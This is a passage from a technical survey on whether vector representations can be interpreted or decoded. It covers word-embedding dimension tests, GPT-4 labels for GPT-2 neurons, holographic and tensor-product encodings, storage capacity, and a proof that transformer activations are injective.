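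Making dimensions readable with SPINE can also make the vectors less useful. Subramanian and colleagues found that vectors with 2,000 or more dimensions were even easier to interpret but did much worse on practical tasks. They point out that a one-hot vector is the extreme case of this trade-off. With 1,000 dimensions and a vocabulary of 17,000 words, SPINE did about as well as the original vectors on most tasks. But when *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure* (2018) applied SPINE to a vocabulary of about 288,000 words, the resulting vectors had an average correlation of 0.21 with human ratings of word similarity, compared with 0.55 for the original GloVe vectors.

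The same study tried giving dimensions a meaning in advance. It assigned each of 300 dimensions a group of words from Roget's Thesaurus and changed GloVe's training so that the words in a group got high values on their dimension. Related words outside the group also got high values, such as "insurgency" and "mujahideen" on the "warfare" dimension. Five participants then each answered 600 intrusion questions, one for each of the 300 dimensions of ordinary GloVe and of the modified version. On average, they answered 85 of the 300 questions correctly for GloVe and 212 for the modified version. Assuming they guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise a dimension's theme, they recognised it in about 10% of GloVe's dimensions and 63% of the modified ones. Individual scores on the modified version ranged from 170 to 242, so a test with only one or two judges could easily mislead.

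However, giving a dimension a name does not guarantee that it has that meaning. The highest-ranked words on the "taste" dimension include "aesthetic" and "elegance", but also "warsaw", "kraków" and "katarzyna". This is probably because "polish", which is at the top of the list, can mean either refinement or the nationality in text without capitals.

### Overlap with word categories

Human judges are slow and cost money, so Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, replace them with a fixed list of over 6,500 words that people have sorted into 110 categories, such as cooking, cars and geography. They reason that people interpret a dimension by trying to group the words with the most extreme values on it, so a program can check whether those words fall into one of the categories.

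For dimension i and a category S_j with n_j words, the score is

IS_ij = 100 × |S_j ∩ V_i(λn_j)| / n_j,

where V_i(λn_j) is the set of the λn_j words with the highest values on the dimension. Şenel and colleagues recommend λ = 5. For a category of 40 words, the program looks at the 200 highest words, and if 10 of the 40 are among them, the score is 25. It does the same with the 200 lowest words and keeps the better result, because a dimension may have its meaning at the negative end. A dimension's score is that of its best category, and the score for the whole set of vectors is the average over dimensions.

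GloVe scored 12.0, and vectors of random numbers scored 5.1. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a random dimension should capture about 0.9% of an average category of 91 words. The random vectors scored higher because the program keeps the best result from 110 categories and two directions, which makes even a meaningless dimension look slightly meaningful. GloVe's score is an average, and its dimensions varied. One was mostly about the sciences, another combined housing, rooms and sciences, and a third was weakly related to many categories.

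Şenel and colleagues also built a set of vectors whose dimensions correspond to the 110 categories, and the set scored 71.3. This high score is unsurprising because they used the same categories to build and score the vectors. The thesaurus experiment is more convincing because the thesaurus groups and the scoring categories come from different sources. That experiment used a modified score that also accepts part of a category if the part has a minimum number of words, and it compared the vectors with two much cruder ways of making dimensions readable.

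| Vectors | Score, minimum 5 words | Score, minimum 10 words | Semantic analogies solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 29.2 | 19.2 | 78.9% |
| GloVe trained with thesaurus groups | 65.2 | 45.9 | 80.0% |
| GloVe projected onto 300 random words | 47.6 | 33.8 | 2.8% |
| GloVe projected onto the thesaurus groups | 65.0 | 54.0 | 12.4% |

The category scores put GloVe and its modified version in the same order as the five participants did. They also show that it is easy to get a high score by projecting vectors onto randomly chosen words. Projecting a vector onto a word means measuring how strongly it points in that word's direction, so the words with the highest values on the new dimension have vectors similar to that word's, and they often belong to one category. The vectors of 300 randomly chosen words are almost certainly independent, so the projection can be reversed exactly and loses no information.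 But it changes the distances between words, and a program needs those distances to solve analogies such as "X is to Y as Z is to what?" by adding and subtracting vectors.

The score also depends on the list of categories. With 30 randomly chosen categories instead of 110, GloVe's original score fell from 12.0 to 8.4. People can group words in almost unlimited ways. For example, Şenel and colleagues mention that snails, tractors and tortoises are all slow. A dimension for slow things would be clear to a person but get a low score if no category matched it. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one.

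### Features that people have rated

Another method is to translate the whole vector into features that people understand. In *Decoding Word Embeddings with Brain-Based Semantic Features*, Chersoni, Santus and colleagues (2021) used ratings that Binder and colleagues collected in 2016. Participants rated 534 distinct words from 0 to 6 on each of 65 features, covering areas such as vision, sound, movement, emotion and social life. "Dog" averages 5.4 for vision and 0.4 for cognition, while "love" averages 0.8 for vision and 4.5 for cognition.

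Chersoni and colleagues trained a linear regression to predict a word's 65 ratings from its vector. For each of the 534 words, they trained it on the other 533, predicted the remaining word's ratings, and compared the prediction with the actual ratings of all 534. With vectors from BERT, a language model released in 2018, the right word was the closest match 30% of the time and among the ten closest 76% of the time. The figures were 18% and 58% with GloVe vectors, and 0% and 1% with random vectors.

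The predictions were best for cognitive, social and causal features, and were also good for some sensory ones, such as colour, loudness and shape. They were worse for most spatial and temporal features, which may be harder to learn from text alone. The features can also show what sets a group of words apart. When Chersoni and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise cooking verbs from the predicted ratings, taste, temperature and smell had the most weight.

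However, this method doesn't test single dimensions. The regression may combine all 300 dimensions of a GloVe vector to predict "loud", so it would do about as well on rotated vectors. Good predictions show that meaningful features are decodable from the vector. The 65 predicted ratings form a new, human-interpretable vector, but predicting them doesn't make the dimensions of the GloVe vector any easier to interpret.

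### Text vectors with named dimensions

*SENTECON* (Lin and Morency, 2023) uses a similar translation to build readable vectors for whole texts. It starts from a lexicon, a list of words sorted into named categories. One of its lexicons is LIWC, which psychologists use to analyse text and which has 52 topic categories. The usual way to turn a text into a vector with a lexicon is to count its words in each category. The resulting vector is easy to read, but counting ignores context, so "bright" counts the same whether it describes a lamp or a student.

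SenteCon instead passes each word in a category through a language model, here MPNet, and averages the resulting vectors to get one vector for the category. It passes a new sentence through the same model and measures the cosine similarity between the sentence's vector and each category's vector, which compares their directions and ignores their lengths. The 52 similarities form the new vector, and each dimension is named after its category. A variant, SenteCon+, averages the vectors of sentences that contain the category's words, taken from the kind of text it will describe.

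To test whether SenteCon's values match the categories they are named after, Lin and Morency had six people rate how strongly each of 100 lines of dialogue from the television series *Friends* expressed each category. The values correlated with these ratings much more strongly than word counts did.

They also measured how well a simple linear classifier could use the vectors, with the following percentages of correct answers:

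| Vectors | Emotion in *Friends* dialogue | Sentiment in film-review sentences | Sentiment in whole film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 46.5 | 67.8 | 76.7 |
| SenteCon | 47.7 | 86.5 | 84.2 |
| SenteCon+ | 54.6 | 88.0 | 86.3 |
| MPNet's own vectors | 58.9 | 89.5 | 89.2 |
| SenteCon+, fine-tuned | 59.9 | 93.2 | 95.0 |
| MPNet's own vectors, fine-tuned | 59.8 | 93.4 | 95.1 |

SenteCon+ scores between 1.5 and 4.3 percentage points lower than MPNet's own vectors. Plain SenteCon scores up to 11 points lower, and on the emotion task it does no better than always guessing the most common emotion, which would be right 48.1% of the time. The gap almost disappears if MPNet is first fine-tuned (trained further on the task). But after fine-tuning on the *Friends* dialogue, SenteCon's values agreed with the human raters much less than even the word counts did.

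Lin and Morency say in their abstract that SenteCon is interpretable with little or no loss in performance and that it agrees with people better than existing methods do. Each claim holds for one version, but no version fully achieves both. They don't know why fine-tuning hurts agreement. One plausible explanation is that fine-tuning rearranges the model's vectors according to the answers to the task, so that similarity to almost any category mainly reflects the likely answer, and the dimensions' names no longer describe what they measure.

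### Labels written by a language model

The vectors inside a language model have far too many dimensions for people to judge each one. The version of GPT-2 that researchers have studied most for this purpose has 307,200 neurons, each of which is one dimension of a vector that the model computes in one of its layers. At SPINE's rate of three answers per dimension, a word-intrusion test would need more than 900,000 answers. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) says that researchers turned to automation because there are so many neurons.

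*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) uses GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2. First, texts are run through GPT-2 and the neuron's value is recorded at every token. A second model, the explainer, then receives the tokens with their values and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to, such as "words for animals" (Atkinson and Feucht's course notes *Automated Interpretability*, 2024).

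The next step tests the label on a different text. GPT-4 gets the label and the text, but not the neuron's values, and simulates the neuron by predicting its value at each token. The label scores well if these predictions match the real values. With the label "words for animals", GPT-4 would predict a high value at "dog" in "the dog chased a ball" and low values elsewhere. If the neuron is equally active at "ball", the label scores lower. Word intrusion can't detect this kind of error unless "ball" happens to be among the few words in the question.

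In an announcement with the same title, OpenAI released labels for all 307,200 neurons and said that GPT-4's labels were worse than those written by people. It also said that the "vast majority" of the labels scored poorly (reproduced in AI Singapore, 2024). Larger explainer models wrote better labels.

A high score doesn't make a label accurate either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined the labels that GPT-4 itself had scored highest, those for the top 0.6% of neurons. The paper took each label to mean that the neuron is active on all texts that refer to a certain concept and on no others. Neurons were active in only 64% of the cases where their labels implied they would be.

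*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* also tested whether the neuron has a causal role in how GPT-2 handles the concept. A neuron might be active whenever a text mentions animals even if no later part of the model uses that activity to process the concept. The paper found little or no causal effect, even for the highest-confidence labels. Requiring a causal role is a stricter standard than human-interpretability, but it matters to anyone who wants to use labels to explain a model's behaviour.

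These results come from the explainer and subject model used in 2023, and the error rates may well be lower with today's models. However, a better explainer helps little if a neuron has no short description. Zhou and Klindt found that a dimension's score is linked to whether it has a counterpart in another model. This would be odd if the explainers had simply invented the patterns, so the scores do seem to reflect something real. But a dimension can have a counterpart in another model and still be labelled wrongly.

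### Labels that fit only one dataset

Bolukbasi and colleagues raised the main objection to such labels in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They found that the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly can share an obvious theme in one dataset and a different theme in another. Someone who looked at only one dataset would conclude that the neuron encodes a single simple concept, when it encodes something more complicated. The researchers attribute this partly to the narrow range of possible sentences in any one dataset.

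For example, on the axis u of the rotated word vectors, "dog" and "rocks" both have a value of 0.71 and "rock" has 0. In a dataset that contains only singular nouns, a high value on u always means "animate", but in one that contains only inanimate nouns, it always means "plural". Each label would get a perfect score on new texts of the same kind, so testing it on new texts from the same source isn't enough.

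One remedy is to collect top examples from many kinds of text. A dataset with all four words, for instance, would expose both labels at once. But no collection covers everything people might write, so this reduces the risk without removing it. Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 search for errors. GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples to a label, the researchers ran these through GPT-2, and GPT-4 revised the label using the neuron's actual values. This raised the scores. Because GPT-4 can invent sentences that a dataset lacks, this method can also expose a label that fits only that dataset.

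Researchers could also accept that a label holds only for a certain kind of text. A psychologist who analyses only film reviews may not care whether the label also fits legal contracts. The label can still be accurate and useful for film reviews, but it needs a new test whenever the kind of text changes.

None of these remedies gives u a simple meaning, because u mixes "animate" and "plural". An accurate label would have to mention both, and a neuron that mixes dozens of properties would need a very long label. In such cases it makes more sense to look for other directions in the same vectors that are easier to describe, or to train the model differently. OpenAI reported that it also improved the scores by training models with different activation functions, which are the formulas that determine a neuron's output from its input.

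## When can symbols be read back out of a vector by design?

A designer can choose an encoder that is guaranteed to have a decoder, instead of training a network and checking afterwards. The simplest such design is random projection, which Ferrone and Zanzotto rate as decodable but not human-interpretable. It gives each symbol a vector of random numbers, and it works because high-dimensional random vectors are almost always nearly perpendicular.

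### Adding up random vectors

Suppose each of the n symbols in a vocabulary gets a vector of d random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/d, so that each vector has a length of about 1. These vectors are the columns of the encoding matrix W. To encode a set of k symbols, we add their vectors to get t. To decode t, we multiply it by the transpose of W, which takes the dot product of t with every symbol's vector.

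If the set is "cat", "mouse" and "swallows", the score for "cat" is

cat · t = cat · cat + cat · mouse + cat · swallows.

The term cat · cat is about 1. Each of the other two terms is a sum of d products of independent random numbers, so it has mean 0 and variance 1/d. The score of a symbol outside the set is a sum of k such terms, so it is noise with mean 0 and standard deviation √(k/d). The scores of symbols in the set are centered around 1, with nearly the same spread. A decoder can therefore accept every symbol that scores above ½.

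With 10 symbols and 740 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.12, so the threshold is more than four standard deviations away from 0. But in a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 9,990 absent symbols that might exceed it by chance. The probability that one of them does so is less than exp(−d/8k), so the expected number of false alarms is less than n · exp(−d/8k). This is below 1 if

d > 8k ln n,

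which comes to 8 × 10 × 9.21, or about 740 dimensions. A bag of one-hot vectors would need 10,000. Doubling the number of symbols in the set doubles the requirement, but doubling the vocabulary adds only about 55 dimensions.

The condition is approximate, and at 740 dimensions the chance of at least one mistake is about 8%. Raising the decoder's threshold to 0.6 lowers that chance below 1%, because false alarms are much more likely than misses. Plate (1995) proved in *Holographic Reduced Representations* that 8(k + 1) ln(n/q) dimensions keep the chance of any mistake below q. For q = 1%, this formula gives about 1,200 dimensions, but his numerical solutions with the best threshold give only about 710.

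Ferrone and Zanzotto give the transpose alone as the decoder because WᵀW is approximately the identity matrix. Each entry of WᵀW is close to the right value, but there are 100 million entries and the small errors add up. In the example, each of the 10,000 scores has a noise variance of 10/740, so the squared reconstruction error is about 135. A decoder that ignored t and always returned zeros would have a squared error of only 10. Although the raw scores approximate the original vector poorly, applying a threshold to them usually recovers it exactly. The transpose's error is therefore a misleading measure of decodability, since it can be large even when the encoder has preserved the information.

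Like any bag of words, the sum loses word order, no matter how many dimensions it has. The decoder can still detect when a word occurs twice, because the word then scores about 2.

### Binding words to roles

To preserve order, an encoder has to change each word's vector according to the word's place in the sentence before adding it to the others. In 1990 Paul Smolensky proposed doing this with tensor products. The tensor product of two vectors is a table of every entry of one multiplied by every entry of the other. The encoder binds each word to a role, such as subject or object, by taking the tensor product of their vectors, and then adds up the tables.

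For example, let each word's vector be its number of vowels followed by its number of consonants, so "cat" is (1, 2) and "mouse" is (3, 2). Let the subject role be (0.6, 0.8) and the object role be (0.8, −0.6). These two role vectors are perpendicular, and each has length 1.

| | Row for vowels | Row for consonants |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" as subject | 0.6, 0.8 | 1.2, 1.6 |
| "mouse" as object | 2.4, −1.8 | 1.6, −1.2 |
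| Sum | 3.0, −1.0 | 2.8, 0.4 |

To find the subject, we take the dot product of each row of the sum with the subject role. This gives 3.0 × 0.6 − 1.0 × 0.8 = 1 and 2.8 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 2, which is the vector for "cat". The object role gives (3, 2), which is "mouse". Swapping the two words changes the vowel row to (2.6, 1.8), so the two sentences have different codes. Recovery is exact because the roles are at right angles, so the dot product with one role cancels whatever is bound to the other. The scheme meets van Gelder's condition for functional compositionality, although neither word's vector appears in the sum.

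The difficulty is that the representation grows quickly as sentences are nested. Binding a word vector of 500 numbers to a role vector of 10 gives a table of 5,000 numbers. If the resulting sentence is the object of another sentence, binding it to that role multiplies the size by 10 again. Four levels of nesting take 5 million numbers. Plate notes that Smolensky suggested a fixed limit on depth, such as four levels, to keep the size manageable.

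### Holographic reduced representations

Plate's alternative keeps every vector at d numbers, however deep the nesting. He compresses the table by adding up its entries along diagonals that wrap around at the edges. This operation is called circular convolution. For vectors a and b, entry j of the result z is

z_j = Σ_k a_k b_{j−k},

where the positions run from 0 to d − 1 and then start again at 0. To get a back, we apply circular correlation with b:

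y_j = Σ_k b_k z_{k+j}.

(Ferrone and Zanzotto print this formula with z and b exchanged, which would return all the entries of a except the first in reverse order.)

With all three letter counts, "cat" is (1, 2, 0). Convolving it with the role vector (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) gives (0, 2, 1), and correlating (0, 2, 1) with the same role vector returns (1, 2, 0). The recovery is exact because the role vector is at right angles to its own shifted copies. Plate calls such vectors unitary. An ordinary random role vector would return "cat" plus some noise. Adding more bound pairs also creates noise, even with unitary roles, because three numbers cannot encode two arbitrary words of three numbers each.

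Ferrone and Zanzotto illustrate the method with the proposition eat(John, apple), which they encode by convolving the vectors for "eat", "John" and "apple". Correlating the result with the convolution of "eat" and "apple" gives approximately the vector for "John". However, circular convolution gives the same result in any order, so eat(apple, John) has the same code. Ferrone and Zanzotto conclude that holographic representations can handle only simple, flat structures.

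That is too harsh, because Plate encodes sentences differently. With ⊛ for circular convolution, his version of the example would be

eat + agent ⊛ John + object ⊛ apple,

where "agent" and "object" are random role vectors. If John and the apple switch roles, the code changes. Plate also uses whole sentences as objects, as in "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish". The order problem remains when a sentence is nested inside another with the same roles, because the agent of the object then has the same code as the object of the agent. Plate's remedy is to shuffle the entries of the two vectors in different ways before convolving them.

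The decoded vectors are too noisy to use directly, so Plate adds a clean-up memory that stores the exact vectors of all known items. The system replaces each noisy vector with the stored vector that has the highest dot product with it. He tested the method with vectors of 512 numbers and got the following scores.

| Sentence | Item to find | Three closest items |
|---|---|---|
| Mark ate the fish. | Who ate | Mark 0.62, John 0.47, Paul 0.41 |
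| Mark ate the fish. | What he ate | the fish 0.69, fish 0.44, food 0.39 |
| Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish. | Who ate, in one step | Mark 0.27, Paul 0.23, Luke 0.22 |
| John ate. | What he ate | food 0.07, the bread 0.06, the object role of "see" 0.06 |

The last row has no right answer, so its scores are low. John and Paul score well in the first row because Plate built each person's vector from three parts: "being", "person" and a random part for that individual. Purely random vectors, like one-hot vectors, are all about equally far apart. Shared parts give similar things similar vectors, but also make them easier to confuse. Plate calculated that the decoder finds Mark with a probability of at least 0.996 if the memory contains three other people, and about 0.984 if it contains 100. These probabilities are over the random choice of vectors. Once the vectors are chosen, the system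 either always decodes a given sentence correctly or never does.

For the nested sentence, Mark's score is only 0.04 higher than Paul's. Extracting the whole clause "Mark ate the fish" first, replacing it with its clean copy, and then decoding who ate restores the wider margin of the first row. But this works only if the clause is already in the clean-up memory. Otherwise, the eater has to be decoded in one noisy step, so deeper nesting still makes decoding less reliable even though the vectors stay the same size.

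### Distributed trees

*Distributed Tree Kernels* (Zanzotto and Dell'Arciprete, 2012) applies the same idea to parse trees, which show how the words of a sentence group into phrases. Its example tree is (A (B W1) (C (D W2) (E W3))), where the Ws are words and the other letters are grammatical categories. The method gives every word and category a random vector and combines the vectors in the order set by the brackets.

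The combining operation must give different results for a with b and b with a, or the order of the branches would be lost. Its result must also depend on which pair it combines first, or the brackets would be lost. Finally, it must preserve lengths and give nearly perpendicular vectors for different trees. Circular convolution fails the first two conditions. Shuffled circular convolution meets both by rearranging the entries of the two vectors in different ways before convolving them. No operation can meet every condition exactly, because there are infinitely many trees and only a limited number of nearly perpendicular directions in d dimensions.

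A distributed tree is the sum of such vectors for all the fragments of a tree. A fragment is a connected part with at least two nodes that includes either all or none of the branches below each node. The sample tree has eight nodes and 17 fragments. An algorithm computes the sum by visiting each node once, without listing the fragments. The dot product of two distributed trees approximates a count of the fragments they share, with less weight on large ones. Zanzotto and Dell'Arciprete found that the approximation was faster to compute than the exact count, correlated with it, and did about as well in two language-processing tasks.

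These tests compare trees, which is easier than recovering them. A decoder can check whether a tree contains a particular fragment by taking the dot product with that fragment's vector, as it would for a word in a set. But the number of fragments grows quickly with the size of the tree. A balanced tree over 16 words, with two branches at every node above the word categories, has about 460,000. If they all had equal weight and different vectors, the noise in 8,000 dimensions would have a standard deviation of about 7.6, compared with a signal of 1. Giving large fragments less weight reduces the noise but makes those fragments harder to detect. A decoder would therefore probably do better by finding small fragments and fitting them together. Ferrone and Zanzotto cite *Decoding Distributed Tree Structures*, a 2015 paper they wrote with Xavier Carreras, but their survey does not report what share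 of trees can be recovered.

### How much fits into one vector?

*A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2018) studies a network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time. At each step, the network transforms its current vector by a fixed rule, such as a shuffle of the entries, and adds the random vector assigned to the new symbol. The latest symbol's vector has not been shuffled, the one before it has been shuffled once, and so on. To find the symbol from five steps ago, the decoder undoes five shuffles and picks the symbol whose vector has the highest dot product with the result.

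For long sequences, accuracy depends on only two things: the number of possible symbols, D, and the ratio of dimensions to stored symbols, d/M. If the decoder may get a fraction ε of the symbols wrong, it needs about

d/M = 4 [ln(D − 1) − ln(2ε)].

For 26 letters and a space, with an error rate of 1%, this is about 29 dimensions per character, so 1,000 dimensions hold about 35 characters. Ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000 need about 620 dimensions for an error rate of 0.1% per word. An ordered list therefore needs no more dimensions than the unordered set at the start of this section. The factor is 4 instead of 8 because every position holds exactly one symbol, so the decoder can compare the scores with one another instead of with a fixed threshold.

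Frady and colleagues found that the theory fitted simulations of every scheme they tested, including shuffled vectors of +1s and −1s, Plate's convolution, a version of it with complex numbers, and random rotations. Setting many entries of the code vectors to zero made no difference until entire vectors became zero. Damage to the stored vector had a gradual effect. By their formula, reversing the signs of a random tenth of its entries is about as bad as losing 36% of the dimensions.

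These vectors store information inefficiently. Ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000 amount to 133 bits of information, so a 620-dimensional vector that stores them holds about 0.2 bits per dimension, while a computer typically uses 16 or 32 bits to store each number. Frady and colleagues cite Plate's 1993 estimate of at least 0.16 bits per dimension. They also found that the total information recoverable from a vector is highest when it holds somewhat too many symbols to decode reliably, and the decoder gets a fair number of them wrong. Decoding every symbol correctly therefore requires storing fewer of them.

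*A comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2020) tested how well different schemes of this kind, collectively called vector symbolic architectures, recover sets of symbols from a list of 1,000 random vectors. The scheme with complex numbers and one whose vectors are mostly 0s with a few 1s were almost perfectly accurate over a large range of settings. This seems to conflict with the finding that all schemes perform alike. However, the comparison counts a complex number as one dimension, although it takes up as much room as two ordinary numbers. Frady and colleagues count it as two, which may explain part of the difference.

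*Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang, 2023) proves how many dimensions are enough for various tasks. The results are growth rates without constant factors, so they do not give a specific number of dimensions. In the table, n is the number of possible symbols and δ is the acceptable chance of failure.

| Task | Entries of the stored vector | Sufficient dimensions grow like |
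|---|---|---|
| Check whether a symbol is in a set of k | Rounded to +1 or −1 | k log(n/δ) |
| Check whether a role–word pair is among k pairs | Rounded to +1 or −1 | k log(n/δ) |
| Check whether a symbol is in a given set in a sequence of L sets, with k symbols in all | Rounded to +1 or −1 | L k log(Ln/δ) |
| Count exactly how many symbols two sets share, with k₁ and k₂ symbols | Not rounded | k₁ k₂ log(1/δ) |

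The top row agrees with the rule for random projection, even though rounding leaves only one bit per dimension. Comparing two sets takes more dimensions than reading one, because every symbol in one set adds noise to every symbol in the other. For two sets of 10 symbols, k₁k₂ is 100. The extra factor L for sequences does not appear in Frady and colleagues' formula. It may come from the method of proof, which splits the dimensions into groups so that shuffled copies of a vector can be treated as independent. Frady and colleagues assume that independence, and their simulations suggest that the assumption causes little error.

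Rounding is safe only if it happens once, at the end. If we add nine random vectors of +1s and −1s and then round, the result agrees with each of them in about 64% of positions, compared with 50% for an unrelated vector. If we round after every addition, agreement with the first vector falls to 50.2%, according to Clarkson and colleagues' formula, so the first symbol is practically lost.

### Matrices for grammar and for adjectives

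Ferrone and Zanzotto also discuss methods that researchers developed to represent the meaning of phrases, and they consider some of these partly decodable. Additive models multiply each word's vector by matrices that stand for its place in the grammar, and then add up the results. For "cows eat animal extracts", the survey's formula gives

2A·eat + B·cows + BA′·extracts + BB′·animal,

where A and B are the matrices for a verb and the noun that depends on it, and A′ and B′ do the same for two nouns. The verb counts twice because it has two dependents. Ferrone and Zanzotto require that any of these structure matrices (A, B, BA′ and BB′) gives approximately the identity when multiplied by its own transpose, and approximately zero when multiplied by the transpose of another. Multiplying the sum by Aᵀ should then leave approximately 2·eat.

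The matrices are square, and multiplying a vector by a square matrix whose transpose undoes it does not change the vector's length. The unwanted terms therefore keep their length and only come to look random, so "approximately zero" cannot be taken literally. If the word vectors have length 1, the three unwanted terms together have a length of about 1.7, nearly as much as 2·eat. The decoded vector is therefore far from 2·eat, and "eat" can be identified only because no other word in the vocabulary has such a high dot product with that vector. This method needs a clean-up step, as Plate's does.

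The example also uses the same matrix B for the subject and the object, so "cows eat sheep" and "sheep eat cows" would have the same code. Using a separate matrix for each relation would fix this. A bigger limitation is that matrices learned from data to represent meaning do not generally have the required property, as Ferrone and Zanzotto acknowledge, so someone has to choose the matrices to make decoding possible.

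In another family of models, nouns are vectors and adjectives are matrices, so "black cat" is the product of the matrix BLACK and the vector for "cat". If we know that the adjective is "black" and its matrix has an inverse, multiplying by the inverse recovers "cat". Ferrone and Zanzotto say that we cannot do the reverse and recover the adjective's matrix by knowing the noun. In two dimensions, suppose "cat" is (1, 2) and "black cat" is (4, 2). The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 1) turns "cat" into "black cat", but so do the matrix with rows (0, 2) and (2, 0) and infinitely many others. The two vectors give two equations for the four unknown entries of the matrix, and with 300 dimensions there are 300 equations for 90,000 unknowns.

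However, a program with a list of all adjective matrices can find which adjective was used by multiplying each matrix by "cat" and checking which product matches the phrase's vector. This identifies the adjective unless two of them turn "cat" into the same vector. The asymmetry that Ferrone and Zanzotto describe is real if the decoder has to consider every possible matrix, but it mostly disappears if the decoder has a finite list.

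### The codebook

All these decoders depend on such a list, usually called a codebook. For random projection, it is the matrix W, which has one vector per symbol. Frady and colleagues' decoder needs the same kind of matrix and the shuffling rule. Plate's needs the role vectors and the clean-up memory. If a tensor product uses perpendicular roles, the role vectors are enough to recover the exact vector for "cat", but the decoder still needs a table of words to identify (1, 2) as "cat".

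The codebook can be much larger than any vector it decodes. For 10,000 words and 740 dimensions, it has 7.4 million numbers. But it is easy to extend, because a new word only needs a new random vector and the old ones don't change. Principal component analysis, by contrast, needs the whole data set to calculate its matrix.

Someone with the codebook can decode a single vector, but an observer without it can learn almost nothing from that vector. If the entries of the code vectors are normally distributed, the sum of the vectors for k different words has the same probability distribution whichever words are chosen. The sum is therefore indistinguishable from noise to this observer, who can estimate k from its length but cannot learn which words are in it.

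This protection weakens as the observer sees more vectors. The dot product of two sums shows roughly how many words they share, so an observer without the codebook can still tell which texts have similar vocabularies. With enough vectors and the texts they encode, the observer can recover the codebook by ordinary linear regression.

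## Can the exact text be recovered from a trained model's vectors?

A language model's activations result from training and aren't designed to be decoded, and several steps in the computation seem to lose information. For example, layers rescale vectors to a standard size and blend the vectors of many positions into one. Many researchers therefore assumed that different texts could produce the same activation. In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that this almost never happens in the most common kind of language model, and they showed how to recover the text.

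The proof covers decoder-only transformers, the design behind GPT-2 and most chatbots. ("Decoder" here does not refer to decoding a vector.) In these models, the activation at each position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it, so only the last position reflects the whole text. The proof shows that, with probability one, any two different texts up to the model's maximum length have different activations at their last positions.

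### Why collisions are exceptional

As an example, a tiny network reads the letters a, b and c as 1, 2 and 3. At each position, it computes the current letter's number plus w times its result at the previous position. The weight w is its only parameter, the number that training adjusts. For a two-letter text, the last result is the second letter's number plus w times the first's. If w is ½, "ab" gives 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 and "ca" gives 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, so the last result can't distinguish them. But two different two-letter texts can give the same last result only if w is exactly 0, ±½, ±1 or ±2. If we draw w at random from a continuous range, the probability of getting one of these seven values is zero.

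Nikolaou and colleagues extend this to transformers with any number of parameters:

1. Take two different texts, and let h(θ) be the squared distance between their last activations when the model's parameters are θ. Transformers are built from operations such as addition, multiplication and exponentials, which makes h real-analytic. This means that near every point it equals a power series. Such a function can't be zero throughout one region and non-zero elsewhere. Either it is zero everywhere, or its zeros have no volume, like seven points on a line or a curve on a sheet of paper.
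2. One choice of parameters that separates the two texts rules out the first possibility. If the texts differ in length or in their last token, we can set the parameters so that the last activation depends only on the last token and its position. If they differ earlier, we can set an attention head, a component that copies information between positions, to copy the first token that differs.
3. The vocabulary and the maximum length are finite, so there are finitely many pairs of texts. The parameters that make any pair collide therefore still have no volume, and random starting parameters avoid them with probability one.

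Training could change this only by moving parameters into the exceptional set. In the tiny network, for instance, it would have to move a whole interval of starting weights to exactly ½. A step of gradient descent, the standard training method, is an analytic function of the weights, so if it sent a whole interval to ½, it would send every starting weight there, which it doesn't. Similarly, with many parameters, a step can stretch or bend the parameter space but flattens it almost nowhere. The probability of a collision therefore remains zero after any finite number of steps, provided that the step sizes are between 0 and 1.

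An exception is easy to build by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding vector. The proof also doesn't cover models that use the ReLU function, which isn't analytic because it is zero for all negative inputs and then rises. This exclusion matters little today, since all 18 models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed, including Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, use analytic functions.

A larger gap is that the proof does not cover clipping (capping the size of weights or updates) or low-precision arithmetic, both of which are common in large training runs. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) notes these exclusions while extending the theorem to other smooth training methods. Nikolaou and colleagues' claim that injectivity is guaranteed in practical training is therefore too strong.

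### Rounding and the search for collisions

The proof also treats activations as real numbers with unlimited digits, while computers round them. With w = 0.49, "ab" gives 2.49 and "ca" gives 2.47, but both become 2.5 if the computer keeps one decimal place.

Rounding makes some collisions unavoidable. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* that a vector of 2,048 numbers with 16 bits each has room for about 1,931 arbitrary tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256. Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, has this vector size and vocabulary but accepts much longer texts, so there are more possible texts than possible 16-bit activations, and some texts must share one. Nearly all of these texts are random strings of tokens, though, so it doesn't follow that two texts a person might write ever share an activation.

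Nikolaou and colleagues searched for collisions among 100,000 prompts (input texts) from Wikipedia, web pages and computer code by comparing the last activations of all pairs, about 5 billion. They counted a distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last. The closest pairs included pieces of code that differed only in blank lines at the end.

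They then took the 10 prompts with the closest activations, extended each with every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, and compared the results. They report comparing more than 343 billion pairs per model, again with no collisions. That count fits Gemma3-1B, but the other model they used, GPT-2 Small, has a smaller vocabulary and would give only about 13 billion pairs if they compared continuations of the same prompt.

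A further test used 10,000 prompts that should all lead to the same next word. Each began with a different passage from Wikipedia and ended with "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The models predicted "dog" every time, but their last activations were still clearly distinct because they depended on the opening passage.

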